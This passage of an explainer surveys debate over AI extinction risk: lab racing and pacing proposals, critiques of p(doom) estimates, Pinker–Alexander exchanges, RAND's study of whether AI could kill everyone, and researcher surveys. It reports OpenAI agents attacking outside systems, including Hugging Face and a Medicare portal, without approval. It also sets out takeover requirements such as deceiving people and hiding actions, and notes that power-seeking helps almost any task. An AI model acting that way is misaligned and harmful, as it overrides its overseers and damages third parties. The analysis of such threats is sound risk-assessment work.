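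Amodei's 2026 essays develop this reasoning. On 26 January he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word warning (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He described a rite of passage for humanity as "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If powerful AI is inevitable, a lab that quits can change only who builds it and how. He also wrote of a "trap", which Quartz identified as the trillions of dollars at stake.

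In June, Amodei proposed government policies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thought a country with powerful AI might have the same advantage over a country three years behind that Second World War marines would have over medieval swordsmen. He therefore wanted democracies to form a coalition, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. At home, he wanted AI regulated like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons, but he didn't want to adopt them before the evidence supported them. Three months later, he asked the whole industry to slow down.

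Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause the training of their largest models for at least six months. When he introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a less flattering account of Musk's motives in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He writes that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Musk, who then set out to build such AI himself and "control as much of it as he could". Musk's later remark that he would at least like to be alive to see how AI turns out also suggests curiosity, a motive unrelated to lowering the risk.

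### An invented example

Suppose a lab holds the following beliefs. The numbers are made up and are nobody's estimate.

| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| The lab quits and the others race | 12% |
| The lab stays and everyone races | 10% |
| All the labs slow down together | 4% |

By staying, the lab lowers the risk by two percentage points, which saves an expected 164 million lives. If every lab believes the same about itself, every lab stays and the risk is 10%. An agreement would lower the risk by another six points, saving an expected 492 million more lives. Each lab has made the right choice given what the others are doing, but everyone is worse off than under an agreement.

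Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for such a situation, but in a strict prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating even when the other cooperates. Suppose one lab breaking the agreement would raise the risk from 4% to 6%. A lab that cared only about survival would have no reason to break it, as long as it trusted the others. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. A lab that also wanted the profits of being first might accept the extra two percentage points of risk, and then an agreement would need inspections and penalties.

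More than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs said in a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

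Even if the lab in the example is right to stay, that doesn't make the 10% risk acceptable. A man who joins a bank robbery to stop the others from shooting anyone may save lives, but he is still robbing the bank. Those who object that AI companies endanger people without their consent can raise the same objection to a careful lab.

### Does another careful lab lower the risk?

The lab's two-point benefit is the difference between two larger effects. Suppose its example and its safety research lower the risk by five points, while the extra competition raises it by three. If the competition instead raises it by six, the risk without the lab would be 9%, not 12%. That is lower than the 10% risk with the lab, so the lab should quit. Nobody has measured either effect, and a modest error in one guess can reverse the conclusion.

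Some evidence suggests that a lab can influence its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, including offices, badges and laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the arrangement remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle the details and publish them.

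Amodei concedes that although a leading company can pull its rivals upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company that isn't in front can still pull others upward to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026) uses that concession against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate".

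They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe. If good engineering and moderate caution are enough, it may be worth losing some time to spread those habits through the industry. If the problem needs many years of research, those habits won't solve it and the lost time matters more. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes the second position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

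The industry's history is also a warning, because people who worried about the existing labs have repeatedly added competitors. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a safer counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, later started xAI.

### Can builders judge their own influence?

Every lab in the example thinks the race is safer with it than without it. If they think so because each considers itself more careful than the average lab, they can't all be right.

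They also have a lot of money at stake in the answer. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Huamani and Chan reported that OpenAI did postpone its own share sale while it continued its safety work.

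Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. The promise to stop is hard to rely on because Anthropic itself would decide whether AI could be built safely.

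A lab with selfish motives could still be lowering the risk, so none of this proves the argument wrong, but it does make a lab's own estimate of its influence weak evidence. Embedded evaluators would help only partly, because they would check whether a lab follows its safety practices, not whether the world is better off with the lab in it.

### Would the others really carry on?

The claim that rivals won't stop is hard to test while everyone who believes it keeps building. Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development, published days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, was a partial test. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported support from two of Amodei's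 fiercest competitors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had opposed slowing down two days earlier, as *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) noted, and the White House resisted. An endorsement is easy to give, but the heads of rival labs were at least more willing to discuss slowing down than the claim would suggest.

Amodei argues, in a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed down more, those projects could pull ahead and neglect the dangers that American companies are trying to prevent. If the Chinese projects escaped disaster, they could give China military dominance.

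Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the rest of his argument more than he supports it. A better model isn't enough to produce drones, which also take minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. An overwhelming American lead might even provoke a war if Chinese leaders decided to act before it became permanent. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that the Chinese state will control it. If nobody can control AI, neither country benefits from winning the race.

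On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Even a low chance can be worth pursuing. In the invented example, if talks had a 5% chance of reducing the risk from 10% to 4%, they would lower it by an average of 0.3 percentage points, saving about 25 million expected lives.

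That assumes failed talks do no harm. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Suppose such a pause, if China refused to join, let a less careful project catch up and raised the risk to 11%. With q as the chance that China agrees, pausing first would lower the risk on average only if

6q > 1 − q, so q > 1/7

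or about 14%. Lifland's plan limits the harm of failure, because if China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. By Amodei's own rule, a pause shorter than the American lead should not put China in front.

The US and Chinese governments have had some contact about AI. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

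### Pacing, a temporary ban and a treaty

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Also, without anyone asking them to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believed that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

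His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading lab admits embedded evaluators.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Huamani and Chan list the possible agreements in the third step from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons, test models before release, or set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The hardest would be "full pacing, or even 'pause'", which would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

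He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he supported trying to bring China into a global pause, which is hard to reconcile with his November statement unless he had meant a pause without China.

Critics mostly attacked the second step. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few labs in one country writing the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for such a waiver a ruse. Amodei modelled his evaluators on bank supervisors, but Karpf pointed out that those supervisors have influence because governments can punish banks. Amodei's November essay partly meets that objection, since he asks for laws that would make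 evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous training.

*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, with a failed test triggering a pause. The proposed international agreement to prevent premature superintelligence would go further by having a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training and track AI chips.

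| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would have to act | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | The speed of progress | Each lab, then democracies, then other governments if possible | No fixed date |
| The 2023 open letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All labs, or governments if labs refused | After at least six months |
| The 2025 call for a prohibition | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
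| Lifland's plan | AI research and development | The United States, then China | When developers know how to build it safely, or if talks fail |
| The international agreement | Large-scale training and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | When development can proceed safely |

A ban in one country doesn't bind companies elsewhere. A treaty would restrain rivals too, so anyone who builds AI only because rivals won't stop should want one. Amodei has another reason to build it. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a long halt would delay that.

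A treaty is also the hardest option to get. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be good, although the group's ambitious plan puts international coordination first.

### What the labs did when they paused

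After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its own model training. Axios reported in July that Altman said the incident had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In November Anthropic adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period between developing a new model and using it for AI research. Neither company required a rival to do the same, so companies can sometimes pause unilaterally despite competition.

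But short pauses may gain very little time. Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay two milestones. His estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the lab keeps to the waiting period throughout the rapid progress he expects.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
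|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as adopted by Anthropic | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland also estimated that delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A lab can therefore announce a pause of several weeks and still reach the dangerous stage almost as soon. Gaining the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would take far stronger measures, and no lab has yet shown that it would keep to them while its rivals continued.

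Governments can also stop a company that would rather continue. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh. This halted sales but not training, and applied only to American companies.

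## The view that the numbers deserve no weight

Most of the arguments so far depend on a probability. A builder compares the risk with and without one company, and Bostrom compares it with the risk of dying anyway. Some critics would discard all these numbers, for two different reasons. One group thinks nobody can justify any probability of extinction by AI, high or low. The other thinks that extinction is very unlikely or that the stories about it are absurd, which is still an estimate, even without a percentage.

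### Narayanan and Kapoor's three tests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the first position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They begin with a political argument. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting. They argue that a government owes people the same explanation when it limits their freedom, especially if the limits hurt some people more than others. For example, a ban on openly released AI models would mostly hurt the people and companies that benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics or companies forecasting AI risk for their own use.

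Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three are missing for estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI.

Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a set of similar events, which insurers have. Such a set is harder to find for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal,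 in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects such a count to give a very low probability of extinction, but only for the AI we have now.

A good theory can make up for a lack of observed frequencies, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large, unseen ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski wrote in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) that the physicists who calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by guessing how much computation a human brain does, but those estimates don't show whether people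 would stay in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on elections does not show any skill at predicting alien landings or extinction. They add that a forecaster could enormously exaggerate rare dangers without anyone being able to tell from their accuracy scores.

They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred. Call the 1% floor ε. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, their average scores differ by roughly ε², or 0.0001. Luck also moves the scores, with a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, so the number of forecasts N must be large enough that

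√(0.1/N) is much smaller than 0.0001

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this would take about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

This calculation overstates the problem because it uses overall scores, in which ordinary events far outweigh rare ones. A better check looks only at events the forecaster rated at 1%. If there were 300 of them, all independent, and none happened, the forecaster was probably exaggerating, since that would occur only about one time in twenty if 1% were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So people can catch a forecaster who inflates rare risks. But the 300 events would be things like coups and bankruptcies, and it is still unclear whether skill at forecasting those carries over to AI.

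### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are inflated. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say a high p(doom) has also become a way for safety researchers to show commitment.

They deliberately leave out most of what might push estimates down, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Estimates may also be pushed down, because employees with shares in AI companies have a reason to think the risk is small and many people would rather not sound like cranks.

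They also argue that unsure forecasters have an incentive to choose from the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. In a footnote, they explain more exactly that the rule rewards giving the mean, whereas someone's "true belief" may be closer to the median. Suppose a person finds 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. The mean is the right number for making decisions, and reporting it isn't exaggeration, because it is the overall probability that person gives to extinction after allowing for doubt about which figure is correct.

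### Alexander's defence of probabilities

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that people need some way to say how unlikely something is. Humans are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require new physics. Percentages express that difference in likelihood better than more adverbs would.

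He also argues that giving a number isn't a claim to know much. You would give heads a 50% chance if you knew a coin was fair, and also if you thought it was biased but didn't know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask the person who gave it.

His third argument is that the numbers are useful in practice. If Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better over time by using that figure than by guessing, because things to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. If critics still object to calling this a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He put the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

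Narayanan and Kapoor cite this post and largely agree with it. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and object only to governments acting on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Alexander's example supports their objection, because people trust Samotsvety for its record on similar questions, and no one has a record on extinction. But his other two arguments don't depend on a record. "20%" still reports a belief more clearly than "fairly unlikely", and Alexander treats an expert's number as a pointer to the expert's arguments, which a government would then have to examine.

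Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than other probabilities. But he says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The 50% depends on how we divide the possibilities. With three outcomes (extinction, lasting loss of control, and neither), the same reasoning would give extinction a one-in-three chance. Complete ignorance therefore doesn't justify any one number, though Alexander is right that nobody is completely ignorant here.

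Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people can communicate well with these numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which puts their limit for optimism near 0.015%. So they have a rough idea of what a low risk would be, but they think nobody can tell whether the actual risk is that low.

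A reader of their essay raised a different difficulty. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a product people will buy. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk. A more modest conclusion is that a single p(doom) is little use to a government, which needs to know how the risk would differ under different policies.

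### Their position in November 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained what they expect instead in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, introduced a research organisation based on a version of this view. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit how quickly it transforms society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them.

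They think the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics both wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome all such obstacles. Giving AI the right aims is only one of the defences they want. They consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected of these.

They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests of it. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They don't give a probability of extinction or say that it is low.

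Slow-moving institutions offer less protection against AI that nobody has chosen to use. A hospital can wait for a clinical trial before it adopts an AI-designed drug, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without anyone's approval. Still, killing everyone would be much harder than breaking into computers, and would probably take laboratories, factories and time.

### Pinker and Alexander

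Steven Pinker objects to the extinction scenario itself. In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from biology, psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He thought that people who fear AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. If so, a person's p(doom) mostly reflects how easily they can imagine extinction.

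Long chains do deserve suspicion. If a story needs five things to happen and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of only about 3%. But there may be several routes to the same end, whose chances add up, and even 3% isn't negligible. Pinker's point about chains is a reason to lower an estimate, but bringing it close to zero would take other arguments.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that such debates reward clever put-downs and do little to show who is right. He praised Alexander warmly but repeated that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

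Pinker also argued against the idea of superintelligence. He thinks people who predict doom imagine intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case needs no special theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. Alexander says the AI models that translate best are likewise the best at writing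 sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two debated whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander thought they would, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023 Pinker noted that the AI of the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander wrote that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

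Alexander clearly has the better argument on whether AI would keep improving. If a forecaster's record matters, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it can, Pinker's record makes him a poor guide to where AI will stop. But even a system that is brilliant at mathematics would need experiments to learn how a new virus spreads, and those would take time and might get it caught. Greater ability also doesn't show that a system would want to harm anyone.

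Pinker answered at much greater length in November. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter in Rand's voice, Alexander puts the odds that AI kills everyone at 25–30%, and Pinker calls those odds "moods with decimal points". Robbins also writes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. If so, they are closer on policy than their quarrel over the odds suggests.

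### LeCun, Ng and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than nuclear war, argued in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to some social animals, they wrote, but engineers have no need to build it into machines. This is a good answer to stories in which AI resents being a servant, but a weaker one to the claim that a system could seek power without any drive to dominate, because money, computers and continued operation are useful for almost any task.

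Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google's deep-learning research, said a week after the May 2023 statement that he could not see how AI could cause human extinction. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), he compared the fear to earlier panics, when people thought lifts would cause brain fever and called the car "the devil wagon". Such a list can't show how often fears prove wrong, since it leaves out the ones that proved right, such as early warnings about lead in petrol. Ng did not claim to have ruled extinction out. He admitted that this wave of fear was supported by scientists he respected, and planned to ask some of those who were worried to explain how extinction would happen.

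The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another participant in the 2022 debate, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, that AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Unreliable systems in wide use, or capable ones in the hands of criminals, could contribute to a war or a pandemic that kills a great many people without causing extinction. Someone who agrees with Marcus can have a very low p(doom) and still want strict regulation of AI.

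### Could AI physically kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer took on roughly the question Ng had asked. Vermeer is a scientist at RAND, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. With an engineer and a mathematician, he tested the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. He described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 article in Scientific American.

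| Method | Would it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all 12,000 or so warheads | People are too spread out, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Possibly, with several pathogens together | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Carbon dioxide | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, with a few hundred million tonnes | Someone would have to make the gases without inspectors noticing |

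Killing the last survivors is very hard. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He concluded that extinction would be very difficult to cause but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed.

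These four requirements are demanding, but they aren't independent. An AI able to run chemical plants in secret could probably also deceive people, and one that had taken over the economy might already meet every requirement except the aim of causing extinction. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI also deals with isolated survivors, sending drones after people in bunkers and submarines. Vermeer's team studied known dangers, so its results apply less to methods that no one has thought of.

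He gave no probability and did not show that AI is safe. He also opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and he thinks they shouldn't give those up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. That is a judgement about values, and his physical analysis doesn't support it. If anything, the analysis went against his hypothesis, since he found two methods that might work.

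### Who gains from talk of extinction

Some critics look at why people talk about extinction at all. In Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls it a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the charge:

- Companies want to advertise, since an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to do office work.
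- They want to distract the public from the harm their products already do.
- They want rules so strict that only a few large companies can meet them.

Alexander answers that researchers outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He adds that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some people have also risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but a company with sincere leaders may still find the warnings useful.

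Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, and that they too have their own reasons, since they want AI left unregulated. He accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

The probability of extinction doesn't depend on whether the people warning about it are sincere or have something to sell. A company's interest in promoting the danger can justify ignoring its chief executive's p(doom), but not the arguments of people who have no such interest.

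Critics can object that talk of extinction distracts from other harms without accusing anyone of bad motives. Ng quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lists discrimination, surveillance and data theft among the real harms that talk of doom obscures. He argues that regulators who spend time on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time for privacy or competition law. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, says the AI labs' preoccupation with a "machine god" makes ordinary dangers worse, and gives the example of an OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal. Researchers can test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms, but even if it does, that doesn't change the chance of extinction.

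### Does ignorance favour carrying on or caution?

Even if no number is justified, a government still has to decide what to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, of arguing that AI will be fine because we have no idea what it will do. That doesn't follow, because if we had no idea, we couldn't rule out either a high risk or a low one.

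Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. They want policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". But they also told governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they thought unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied in the comments on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also asked whether policies shouldn't do some good if the risk is high.

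People who favour caution, such as Häggström, argue from the same ignorance that developers should bear the burden of proof. Gowers's position is milder. He joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor presume that people should be free to build things until someone shows good reason to stop them, while Häggström presumes that nobody may do something that might endanger everyone until they show it is safe. Not knowing the odds doesn't give us a reason to prefer either presumption. Narayanan and Kapoor's works well for most new products, because their makers can correct mistakes, but it is less convincing when nobody would survive the mistake.

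Refusing to give a number also doesn't keep numbers out of the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying superintelligence would cost ten million lives and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it cost if the risk were above

10 million / (0.1 × 8.2 billion) ≈ 1.2%

Anyone who rejected the delay on those terms would be acting as if the risk were lower than that. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody can justify "a tenth of the risk" either, and that a badly designed delay might make things worse. But by the same standard, the sceptic would also need evidence for the advice to carry on.

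In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that governments can take the danger seriously without trusting such guesses. He accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but points to ways of describing uncertainty that don't require experts to give a single probability. Some measures are also worth taking at almost any level of risk. Vermeer recommends better surveillance for pandemics, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and more research on AI safety, all of which would help even if AI never threatened anyone. The case for banning superintelligence depends more on the level of risk, because a ban would mean giving up a great deal if the risk were negligible, while going without one could lead to human extinction if the risk were high.

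## Can the probability be estimated?

Researchers can use the past to estimate the chance of human extinction from natural causes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts this chance below one in 870,000 a year. There is no comparable record for AI, so researchers have mostly asked people what they think the risk is, then looked for signs that some of those people know more than others.

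### The AI Impacts survey

The most widely quoted survey figures date from 2023, which is old for this field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about one in seven (2,778) took part. Each participant answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

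| What would cause the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The 16.2% is based on 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

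The question about control produced the highest figures, although losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. Each group had hundreds of people, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The wording probably changed the answers, perhaps by giving people something more definite to imagine.

Wording affected the survey's dates even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. Machines that outperform humans at every task could also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes an earlier round in which researchers' answers differed depending on whether they were given a year and asked for the probability or given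 a probability and asked for the year. The organisers averaged the two sets of answers.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and some asked respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. AI Impacts checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about those groups, but nobody knows whether the people who answered were more worried about AI than those who didn't.

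About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers didn't regard the danger as absurd, but much weaker evidence that the chance is near 5%, because the answers changed so much with the wording of the questions.

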